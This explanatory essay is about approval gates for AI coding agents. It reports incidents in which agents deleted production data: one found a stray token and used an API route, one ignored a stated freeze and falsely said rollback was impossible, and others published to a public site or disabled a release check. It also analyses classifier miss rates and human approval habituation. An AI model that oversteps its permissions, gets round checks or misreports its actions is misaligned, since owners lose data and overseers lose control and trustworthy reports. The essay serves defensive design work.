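Crane wanted destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, for example by text message. Railway instead made the deletion reversible. An agent with a broad token can still remove a volume without asking anyone, and the business that depends on it would presumably still go offline. The business's owner now has two days to notice, much as Apple's one-hour delay gives the owner of a stolen phone time to react.

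A two-day grace period is probably long enough for a deletion, because a company whose database has vanished will usually hear from its customers within hours. It also suits Railway's other customers better than confirmation by text message, which would stop every automated job that legitimately deletes a volume at night. Those jobs are a large part of what the API is for. A grace period would not help with an action that takes effect somewhere else, such as a payment or a leaked document.

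### Replit and the freeze that nothing enforced

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, an agent deleted another production database after Jason Lemkin had told it in capital letters to stop changing things. Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from descriptions in ordinary language. The database held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

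Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", during which the agent was supposed to change nothing. According to SaaStr, he had repeated the instruction eleven times. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he restored it using the rollback function, which the agent had said wouldn't work. The agent also said it had "panicked" at some empty search results, but its statements about its own motives deserve no more trust than its statement about the rollback.

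The agent reached the database despite a prohibition, but there was no approval gate for it to bypass, so this was not a failure of coverage. The freeze existed only as words in a conversation. SaaStr writes that enforcing a real freeze was "simply impossible" on Replit at the time. The agent didn't need a borrowed token or another route to the live data, because that data was in the same database it used for development, and its job gave it full access.

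At Replit, nothing enforced the instruction that the agent ignored, and the shared database made the failure much worse. The PocketOS agent had also ignored written instructions, but Railway did have a real safeguard, a grace period that applied to its dashboard and not to its API. Extending it to the API was an obvious repair. Replit had no such safeguard to extend, and because eleven warnings had already failed, a more emphatic twelfth would probably not have helped either.

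Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced several changes within days. The most important was to separate the development database from the production one. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, so later development work doesn't directly change live data. Masad also promised better rollback and a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it was a true freeze.

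Lemkin could only state his prohibition in conversation. A Claude Code user can save a prohibition as a deny rule, and Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that even the user's own later request can't override the rule.

### An engineer's access at Amazon

In December 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, interrupted a service that customers use to track their cloud spending for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a report by the Financial Times, whose sources said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and the agent chose to delete the environment and rebuild it. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave such agents the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that nobody had required a second person's approval, which such changes normally need.

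Amazon rejected the story and attributed the interruption to "misconfigured access controls", which could have caused the same trouble with any tool or with a person typing commands. It said that the event affected one service in one region and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

The two accounts disagree about whether to blame AI, but they give similar explanations of how the incident happened. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and the agent worked with those permissions. According to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation by default, so a prompt may well have appeared at some point. But it seems that no second person reviewed the action. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which suggests that the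 lack of review played a part.

### What agents tried inside Anthropic

Anthropic has published two sets of examples from its own staff's use of Claude Code, and only one of them consists of actions that auto mode is known to have stopped. In the August announcement of auto mode as the default, Anthropic listed three:

- An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier refused, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next.
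- In a long session, an agent tried to shut down processes across some two thousand containers (isolated units that run programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.
- A user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent reached for a role with full control of the company's cloud account. The classifier caught the mismatch.

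Of the three cases, the failed upload is most like people falling back on a passcode, because the agent's first route stopped working and it turned to one with weaker protection. The agent probably wasn't trying to leak anything, but a public site would have made the report available to everyone as well as its intended reader.

Anthropic adapted the second set of examples from its internal incident log to illustrate what auto mode is for. In one, a check before a software release failed, and the agent retried the release with the check switched off. In another, the agent responded to a login error by searching settings and files for other tokens. Anthropic writes that auto mode would block both actions, but doesn't say whether anything blocked them at the time.

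Agents apparently completed some of the actions in that log. Anthropic mentions one that deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. These incidents were among the company's reasons for building auto mode.

"Would block" is also a prediction, because the classifier makes mistakes. When Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, the full system let 17% of them through. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. The sample is small, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

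The PocketOS incident also began with a search for other tokens. Both agents hit a credential problem and looked for a way to continue. The agent at PocketOS found a token that worked.

### How many developers had already said yes

Anthropic's figures for June 2026 show that it was very common for Claude Code users to turn off approval prompts in advance, which meant the agent didn't need to find a way around them.

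| Standing permission in Claude Code, June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users whose rules allowed any shell command | 5% |
| Further users with rules nearly as broad | 43% |
| Users who had ever turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that began with the prompts off | 25% |

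The shell is the program that runs typed commands, so a rule that allows any shell command allows nearly anything the user could do at the keyboard. The "nearly as broad" rules cover interpreters such as Python.

Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. On the first reading, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. Even on the second, about 24% of all active users had a rule that let almost any command run in Manual mode without a prompt. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

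Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends turning the prompts off only inside isolated containers and virtual machines, where an agent can do limited harm to anything outside. Some of the sessions in the 25% probably ran in such environments, but Anthropic doesn't give a breakdown. A few protections also remain with the prompts off. For example, deny rules still block actions, and ask rules still bring up a prompt.

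These numbers are for Claude Code shortly before auto mode became the default on most plans. New users now start with the classifier, but users who had deliberately chosen another mode keep it unless they accept a one-time offer to switch. The numbers also cover only Claude Code, and developers who use other agents may behave differently.

A developer who runs the same tests fifty times a day has good reason to stop approving each run. But a rule that allows every Python command also allows a program that finds a stray token and contacts a hosting company. Under that rule, an agent could do what the PocketOS agent did, and Claude Code would never show a prompt.

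### Why auto mode sets the broad rules aside

Auto mode suspends such rules because they take effect before the classifier checks a command. Anthropic points out that the classifier would otherwise miss the commands that can do the most damage. The suspended rules include those that allow any shell command, interpreters such as Python, Node and Ruby, and the commands that package managers use to run scripts.

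Users lose little convenience by this. In Manual mode, a broad rule saves them from frequent interruptions. In auto mode, the classifier interrupts them only when it blocks something and the agent has to ask, so the old rule would prevent few interruptions and remove most of the protection.

Anthropic admits that its list of dangerous rules is based on what it has seen in real use and "will inevitably be incomplete". The list might omit a rule for a less common program that can also run arbitrary code. Users who don't want to depend on the list can have Claude Code send every shell command to the classifier.

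The broad rules apply again in Manual mode, so someone who leaves auto mode to review a delicate task personally may get fewer approval requests from Claude Code than they expected if they forgot a rule they wrote months ago. The auto mode setup command offers to delete such rules permanently.

### Sorting the cases by route

Of the five kinds of weaker route that approval gates share with phones, four appear in these cases.

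| Case | Kind of route | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Another door to the same action: the API instead of the dashboard | The agent deleted the data; Railway recovered it |
| Replit | None, because there was no gate to go around | The agent deleted the data; Lemkin recovered it |
| AWS | A standing permission: the agent had an engineer's overly broad access | 13-hour interruption, according to the Financial Times |
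| Report sent to a public site | Another door: a public service instead of the internal drive | The classifier stopped it |
| Mass shutdown of processes | None; the commands went to the classifier | The classifier stopped it |
| Full control instead of billing access | A change to the gate's own settings: a role with more power than the user had asked for | The classifier stopped it |
| Release with the check switched off | A change to the gate's own settings | Anthropic says auto mode would stop it |
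| Search for other tokens | A substitute proof: a credential meant for something else | Anthropic says auto mode would stop it |
| Broad allow rules and sessions without prompts | A standing permission | Anthropic's figures don't cover harm |

Some of these cases fit more than one row. PocketOS lost its data through a route its approval gate did not cover, but the agent used a substitute proof to get access to that route. That proof was a token, which was also a standing permission that remained valid after it had served its purpose. Closing any one of these three gaps might have prevented the deletion. None of the cases involves a gate that cannot run, but that may only be because nobody has published one.

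In all three cases that caused damage, the agent did the harm without defeating a working check, using access it already had or found in a file. A better prompt in Railway's dashboard would have changed little for PocketOS, because the agent never used the dashboard.

These incidents don't give a failure rate. An angry founder with an audience will publicize an agent that deletes the company's database, but people don't hear about the agent that found a token and left it alone, or the company that quietly restored its backup. Anthropic selected its three stopped incidents to show that its product works, and nobody outside the company can count the incidents the product missed.

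Anthropic also examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, these figures don't show how often ordinary sessions go wrong. The people who chose each mode may also have been doing different work. Anthropic didn't report how many of the harmful actions were allowed by a saved rule without a prompt being shown.

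## What happens when an automatic check hands the decision to a person?

When Claude Code's classifier keeps blocking an agent, auto mode pauses and a person decides instead. Much like the passcode, the person is a second check that takes over after the first has refused several times. In Anthropic's experiment, people were far worse than the classifier at spotting dangerous commands. But users know what they want the agent to do, which the classifier has to infer from their messages.

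### Three blocks in a row

When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way. The user sees a notification and can approve the action by hand from a list of recent denials. Claude Code prompts the user for a decision only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in the session. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. Anthropic explains that users can't change either limit. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but the session total keeps growing until it triggers a prompt.

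The three-block limit therefore mostly catches an agent that is stuck on one step. If the agent makes harmless progress between blocks, it can be blocked 19 times before a person has to respond.

At the launch in March 2026, Claude Code ended the whole run if it reached a limit and had nobody to ask, according to Anthropic. Now it refuses only the blocked action, so more overnight jobs finish, but the classifier has more chances to make a mistake.

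An iPhone asks for the passcode after five failed fingerprint scans. A failed scan is less informative than a block in Claude Code, because the finger may be a stranger's or just the owner's wet finger. The passcode then provides new evidence, because a stranger would have to know it. After three blocks in Claude Code, the classifier has classified three actions as dangerous or unauthorised, but the user can overrule it with a key press. The protection then depends entirely on the user's judgement.

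One good reason to let users overrule the classifier is that, according to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean it lacks context about their systems. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If those errors were independent, it would block three harmless actions in a row about once in 16 million sequences. So when this does happen, the cause is probably a single gap in the classifier's knowledge that the user can often fill in seconds, such as a company server it doesn't recognise.

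Many people who approve an action after three blocks will be right to do so. Anthropic doesn't publish how often decisions are handed to a person this way, or how many of those cases involve a real danger. It does report that about 10% of recent sessions at one customer, Gusto, included at least one block.

### What 1,053 testers approved

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how well people catch dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

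The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Late in a session, testers refused 5% of dangerous commands, which is close to no scrutiny. For comparison, Claude Code users refuse 3% of all permission prompts, including harmless ones. The comparison is rough because the two groups were doing different work.

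The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic treats this as a sign that people look harder at some requests than at others. That may be true, but many rejections are probably ordinary revisions rather than caught dangers, since the option for refusing, "No, keep planning", lets the user tell the agent what to change. A plan also arrives at a natural pause in the work, when the user expects to make a decision.

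### Either approval, or both

Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that a tester refused. The remaining counts can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These counts allow a calculation that Anthropic didn't publish. Suppose every block went to a person, whose approval was enough to run the command. The 116 commands that the classifier allowed would run, as would the 800 that it blocked but the tester approved, for a total of 916 of 1,053 (87%). Either approval would be enough, as with the finger and the passcode. If each command needed both approvals, only 110 (10.4%) would run.

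The classifier alone would have let 116 commands through, or 11.0%. Requiring a person's approval as well would have stopped only six more. Letting the person overrule the classifier would have let 800 through. The testers' attention is the same in both cases, so nearly all of the difference comes from how the gate combines the classifier's decision with the person's.

People also did worst on the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, catching 5% of them compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Presumably some dangerous commands are hard for both people and the classifier to tell from harmless ones.

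The 87% figure is a worst case for Claude Code, because most blocked commands go back to the agent without reaching a person. For those that do reach a person, the relevant share is 800 out of 937, or 85%, if users behave as the testers did. Codex is stricter, because its reviewer can refuse even a retry that the user has approved.

### Would people look harder after three blocks?

The testers may have been less careful than real users because they weren't working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a database were deleted. Anthropic also sells the product that did better, and it doesn't say how many different dangerous commands the study used. If there were only a few, the 89% might depend heavily on which ones Anthropic chose.

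In the study, the dangerous command arrived among routine requests, but in auto mode a hand-over prompt may follow an hour without one. The early rate of 17% is therefore probably a better guide than the late rate of 5%. A user who notices that the classifier has just refused three times may do much better than either rate.

Developers' own accounts give some support to this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. A hand-over prompt will often fall into both categories. But 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Nearly half said they read requests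 carefully, which is hard to reconcile with a 13.6% catch rate unless the testers were unusually careless or the respondents overstated their care.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to testing the hand-over itself. In its experiment, 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action. For another, a model let eight actions through and passed the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant.

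People approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions that the model passed to them, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that people checked more carefully when a model had already handled the routine requests.

Some of the overreach was mild, and most participants were happy for the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight. Excluding that action lowers the approval rates to about 40% and 32% but leaves a similar gap between them. The prompts also described each action in the same words for both groups, so the experiment doesn't show what people would do if the prompt warned them that a check had already refused the action.

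A third group wrote their own rules in advance and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. When the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions. Yan cautions that this rate isn't directly comparable, because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw. Still, people who want to be asked don't necessarily scrutinise the request.

### Why catch rates differ so much

People caught far more unsafe requests in Yan's experiment and in another study than in Anthropic's. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each from an AI agent, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests. Another group saw a prompt that repeated the user's original restriction and explained what the action would lead to, and refused 76%.

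| Who decided, and on what | Unsafe requests among those shown | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | One per session | About 17% |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | One per session | About 5% |
| Yan's participants, every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Yan's participants, actions a model passed on | 7 of 10 | 54% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
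| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, prompt showing the consequence | 6 of 12 | 76% |

The studies used different kinds of requests, so the table can't isolate a cause. The rates in Anthropic's study were probably low partly because unsafe requests were rare. Its testers also had to write code, whereas participants in the other two studies only had to judge requests. Ordinary work with an agent is more like Anthropic's study in both respects.

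If most requests a classifier hands to users are false alarms, users will learn that the right answer is usually yes, and they may then approve the rare dangerous request too. A classifier with fewer false alarms would therefore also make the human check that follows more useful.

Volunteers took a median of 33 seconds to decide with the better prompt, compared with 16 for the ordinary one, and approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests (86% against 92%). Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. When Hossain and colleagues presented the same facts as a plain log in time order, people refused 67.5% of the unsafe requests. The further gain from organising the facts around the consequence was uncertain. Spending half a minute on each decision would be a burden fifty times a day, but this prompt appears only after three blocks.

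### Habituation

Habituation means responding less to something as it keeps recurring. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, cites earlier research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits that pattern, although tiredness could also have contributed.

Similar evidence comes from real projects, where people review the code that agents write. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written changes to public software projects over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last.

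Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell during those months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved. Better code deserves more approvals and needs fewer comments, so the figures fit both habituation and justified trust. Yu and colleagues favour habituation but acknowledge that they didn't directly measure the code's quality. Anthropic's study doesn't have this problem, because the inserted command was dangerous whenever it appeared.

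Some people give up on prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, with slight overlap, the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. Because the reports cover only cases where damage occurred, they can't show how often prompts prevented it.

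Experienced users may be replacing approval of each action with watching and interrupting. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber summarises research by Anthropic in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching and interrupting works well when an agent is slowly heading in the wrong direction, but it would have done little for PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

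### How often the classifier misses

The classifier did worse on real cases than on the study's commands. In Anthropic's March test, it missed 17% of 52 cases, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Some cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so people had caught dangers that the classifier might miss.

The 17% is partly a result of reducing false alarms. The classifier first runs a fast filter that errs towards blocking, then a slower review that rechecks whatever the filter flagged.

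| March 2026 tests | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage can only release what the first has blocked, so an action runs if either stage approves it. Auto mode therefore has a small version of the hand-over problem even before a person is involved. Anthropic accepted missing more risky actions, presumably because a tool that wrongly stopped one harmless action in twelve would drive many users back to running without any checks.

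Later tests went better. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns against treating that figure as the miss rate in ordinary use. In another test, commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with the safeguards off, so auto mode had very little to prevent.

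Auto mode also did better than manual approval in the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, at every level of severity. None of these results comes from a test independent of Anthropic, but the classifier could have missed several times as many commands and still done better than the testers.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In March it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. This advice is compatible with the 13.6% result if the review is rare and deliberate. An engineer who checks one database change, knowing what could go wrong, is much better placed to judge it than a tester who has already answered fifty prompts is to judge the next one.

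A person's review protects most when it is added to the classifier's check. Ask rules seem to replace that check for the chosen actions, because they take effect before the classifier runs. That is reasonable for a few actions that the user will actually read. For frequent actions, the tester study suggests letting the classifier decide.

### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the current text, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, these systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a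 machine produces.

The article doesn't require a prompt before every action, and a prompt alone may not satisfy it. Oversight is hard to call effective if overseers approve nearly every request, including dangerous ones. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough either, since a person can know about habituation and still click through the next prompt.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate.

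Two people can still miss most dangerous commands if neither is paying attention. If each independently caught 13.6%, together they would catch about 25%. The article also requires both to have the necessary competence, training and authority, which should help, but it doesn't set a catch rate.

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. An ordinary coding agent probably won't count as high-risk even then, because the classification depends mainly on what a system is for. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

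## How can an approval gate be built so that no route is weaker?

If approval requires something that software can't supply, software can't approve its own request, even when the person approving barely reads the prompt. Tempo, a blockchain company, requires a fingerprint. *Human Authorization in Agentic Workflows* (Da Silva, 2026) describes the company's system, which is called Voight-Kampff.

Da Silva worries that an AI agent or malware on a developer's laptop can use the credentials stored there. GitHub, the website where Tempo's developers review their code, can't distinguish such a request from one the developer made. The fingerprint is meant to show that an authorised person wanted this particular change.

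### One code change through Tempo's gate

A change starts as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues review before anyone merges it into the main code. Each reviewer must first register their Mac. Tempo's program creates a private key in the Mac's Secure Enclave, and Tempo's server stores the matching public key under the reviewer's name. The private key uses `biometryCurrentSet`, so it works only with the fingerprints enrolled when the key was created. The key never leaves the Secure Enclave, so an agent that copied every file on the laptop wouldn't have it.

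An approval then goes through six steps:

1. GitHub blocks the merge until Tempo's server reports a pass, known as a status check. Without this block, anyone could merge the change and ignore the fingerprint system.
2. A reviewer approves the pull request on GitHub, which notifies Tempo's server. The server verifies GitHub's signature on the notification, so nobody else can invent a review.
3. The server confirms that the review applies to the latest version of the code and creates a request that soon expires. An approval of an earlier version therefore can't cover code that someone added later.
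4. The reviewer's Mac shows a Touch ID prompt with the repository, the pull request and the commit, which is the exact version of the code. Reviewers can see whether it matches the review they have just left.
5. After a matching touch, the key signs a short message containing the request's ID, the decision, the time and an identifier for the key. Software can't produce this signature without the finger.
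6. The server checks the message, writes the result to a table that nobody can later alter, and reports the pass to GitHub.

The checks in the last step each close a different gap.

| What the server checks | What could happen without the check |
|---|---|
| The request belongs to this reviewer, is still open and hasn't expired | Someone answers a colleague's request, or an old one |
| The signed ID and decision match the request | A signature for one change approves another |
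| The time in the message is recent | Someone keeps a signed approval and sends it later |
| The key belongs to an active device registered to the reviewer | A lost or retired Mac can still approve changes |
| The signature fits the stored public key | Anyone who can reach the server can write their own approval |

NIST sets similar limits for logins that people confirm on a second device. Each secret works only once, and the login has to finish within ten minutes.

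Tempo's server also allows only one open request per reviewer, so overlapping prompts don't confuse people about what they are approving. The process adds one touch to an ordinary review. Da Silva considers speed a security requirement, because people tend to bypass or disable controls that make everyday work painful.

The message that Tempo's key signs contains the request's ID but not the code change. Only the server's records link the two, so an attacker who controlled the server could attach a genuine signature to a different change. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposed login design for AI agents, prevents this by having the approver's passkey sign a hash of a record that includes the action. A hash is a short digest that changes if any part of the record changes, so a service can verify for itself what the person approved. But most phones let the owner use a passkey with the passcode,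 so the signature doesn't prove that anyone used a fingerprint. Tempo could tie the approval to the code change and still prove fingerprint use by adding the commit's identifier to the message that its key signs.

Neither signature proves what the reviewer saw. The description in Tempo's prompt comes from a program on the reviewer's Mac, and the reviewer has to trust that nobody has tampered with that program.

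### What Tempo's account leaves open

Da Silva doesn't explain what happens when a reviewer's sensor is broken. The key won't accept a password, so that reviewer can't approve anything. If the review policy lets a colleague approve with their own fingerprint instead, that route is equally strong. An administrator who lets the change through without a fingerprint check would give the gate a weaker route.

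Registering a new device is a more serious risk, because anyone who can add a key under a reviewer's name no longer needs the reviewer's finger. If the reviewer's ordinary login is enough to register a Mac, the gate is only as strong as that login, one of the credentials da Silva worries about. Registration will also be fairly common, since `biometryCurrentSet` disables the key whenever its owner enrols another finger. Tempo could require a signature from the reviewer's old key, or a colleague's confirmation if that key is gone. NIST similarly treats changing the phone number that receives login codes as adding a new means of authentication, subject to the same rules.

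The block on merging depends on GitHub's settings. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the rules for a protected branch don't apply to the repository's administrators unless the owner turns on a setting that includes them. Anyone with write access can also mark a status check as passed, unless the owner has told GitHub to accept that check from only one app. Many coding agents have write access because they need it to submit their work. Tempo may well have configured both settings correctly, but da Silva says only that the branch requires the check.

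GitHub also offers a newer system called rulesets, which administrators can edit or temporarily disable. GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository* explains that nobody can edit an organisation's ruleset from the settings of a single repository. A company can therefore set the merge rule at the organisation level, so that people who administer only one repository cannot change it.

Rulesets allow exceptions too. Someone with an ordinary bypass has to invoke it explicitly, which leaves a prominent record in the audit log. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) introduced an exemption that "silently skips enforcement", intended for trusted automation that makes many changes. Exempting an AI agent's account, which might seem to fit that description, would remove the gate for the account that most needs one. GitHub's *Repository rulesets user bypass and branch renaming* (2026) announced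 that owners could add individual users to the bypass list without creating a team. This is convenient, but makes it easier for a list to fill up with forgotten exceptions.

Even a perfect merge rule covers only merges, so an agent on a developer's laptop can bypass it if that laptop can send code straight to the production system. Tempo uses the same fingerprint system for other sensitive actions, which is the right response if those actions include every way of changing production.

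### Santa's gate on launching programs

Santa is an open-source tool that controls which programs may run on a Mac. Its developer, North Pole Security, sells a management service called Workshop, and since early 2026 Workshop customers have been able to require a fingerprint before a program starts. *Announcing Touch ID for Santa* (Markowsky, 2026) gives the example of Chrome, which has a launch option called remote debugging that lets other programs control the browser, including any websites where the user is logged in. AI coding tools often use this option. Santa can let Chrome open normally and require a fingerprint only when something launches it with remote debugging.

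Santa suspends the launch until the finger matches, so the user doesn't have to start again. A rule can also depend on which program is doing the launching. North Pole Security's *The Complete Guide to CEL in Santa Rules* (CEL is the language of the rules) includes an example rule that blocks a download tool only when an AI agent started it. An organisation could require a fingerprint there instead of blocking the tool.

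Santa's rules apply whichever agent makes the request, an advantage over a prompt inside one agent's own program. But a touch approves only the launch, so once Chrome is running with remote debugging, the agent can do many things in it without another prompt. By contrast, each of Tempo's approvals covers one version of one code change.

Several of the phone's weaker routes also exist here. An Apple Watch can replace the fingerprint if the owner has set it up for authentication. The watch has no fingerprint reader, so its approval is weaker evidence of who is there. That weakness matters less for a gate that only has to keep out the agent.

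A rule can also let repeats go through without another touch for a set period. The guide suggests 60 minutes for one kind of high-impact administrative command. In that hour, an agent could run the command against many targets with one approval. North Pole Security's *Announcing Santa 2026.1* says the option is meant to prevent "authentication fatigue". That is a sensible reason to use it for a program someone opens all day, but a poor one for a command that can delete things.

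Macs running a Santa version older than 2026.1 can't apply the Touch ID requirement, so they either allow or block the program, depending on how the administrator wrote the rule. If the rule falls back to "allow", a Mac that has missed the update has no gate for that program.

Some gaps come from Santa's scope and default settings. Santa doesn't check scripts or the code libraries that a running program loads, according to North Pole Security's *Known limitations*. Agents write and run scripts constantly. To control these scripts, an organisation would have to gate the program that runs them, which would also interrupt harmless work. By default, Santa is in Monitor mode, which allows any program that no rule covers. In Standalone mode, where the user decides whether to allow unfamiliar programs, Santa accepts a password as a fallback unless the administrator turns this off, according to North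 Pole Security's *Keys*.

The same settings page shows how hard it is to fail closed consistently. An option named `FailClosed` makes Santa refuse a program when Santa runs out of time to decide, but is off by default. Since version 2026.9, however, Santa's two stricter modes have by default refused a program if Santa can't read its file or the file changed during launch. This helps ensure that the program that runs is the one Santa checked.

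### Principles for a gate without a weaker route

The service that holds the code or data should enforce the gate. A prompt in the agent's own program covers only the requests that pass through that program, as PocketOS found. *Multi-party Approval*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a gate built into the database engine, which intercepts a protected operation whether someone types a command or clicks a button on the website. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) also recommends safety policies at the API level and constraints that agents can't override. The centre issued this guidance in May with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency.

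Customers can't add such a check to somebody else's service. They can come close by giving the only powerful credential to a small program of their own that requires human approval before using it. This works only if no other copy of the credential is accessible.

An agent should also have only the access its task needs, and only for a limited time. A credential that can't delete a database protects the data even if the agent misunderstands its task and the approver isn't paying attention. Abdelwahab describes a newer way to connect agents to Railway, in which the owner chooses which projects the agent may reach and the agent gets short-lived tokens that are never stored in a file. PocketOS's agent could not have found such a token months later.

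Some agents manage databases and need the power to delete them. For these agents, each approval should cover one action. North Pole Security's *Multi-Party Approval (MPA)* describes Workshop's system for requiring a second administrator's approval. When the first administrator later sends the approved request, Workshop runs it only if it is identical to the one approved. The approval then expires, so nobody can use it twice. Snowflake has a similar rule and gives the requester three days to run the approved command. Three days is probably fine for changing a security setting, but a command such as "delete all inactive accounts" could affect different accounts by then. A short expiry is safer when the result depends on when the command runs.

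Anyone who can change the gate or its list of approvers can bypass it, so enrolment and settings need a check at least as strict as the action itself. Workshop's system always requires a second administrator to change the approval settings, turn the system off or create an API key, and no administrator can remove this protection. Snowflake requires every approval policy to cover changes to the policy itself. It also prevents anyone from deleting an approver's account and requires approval to reset an approver's password. The Australian guidance adds that agents should never be able to change their own privileges.

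Workshop's system still has an optional setting that lets requests made with an API key skip approval, so that automated jobs don't have to wait for people. This removes much of the protection where software is concerned. Creating a new key would still need approval, but an agent that found an existing one could act without asking anybody, as at Railway before its repair. An organisation that runs AI agents should probably leave the setting off.

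Delay and undo protect against dangerous requests that everyone misses. Abdelwahab advises people to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Besides its 48-hour delay, Railway lets customers collect changes and review them together before any take effect. The undo period also needs protection, because someone who can shorten it to zero can make a deletion permanent. Snowflake lets customers require approval before anyone changes how long it keeps old data. For a payment or a published document, the delay has to come before the action.

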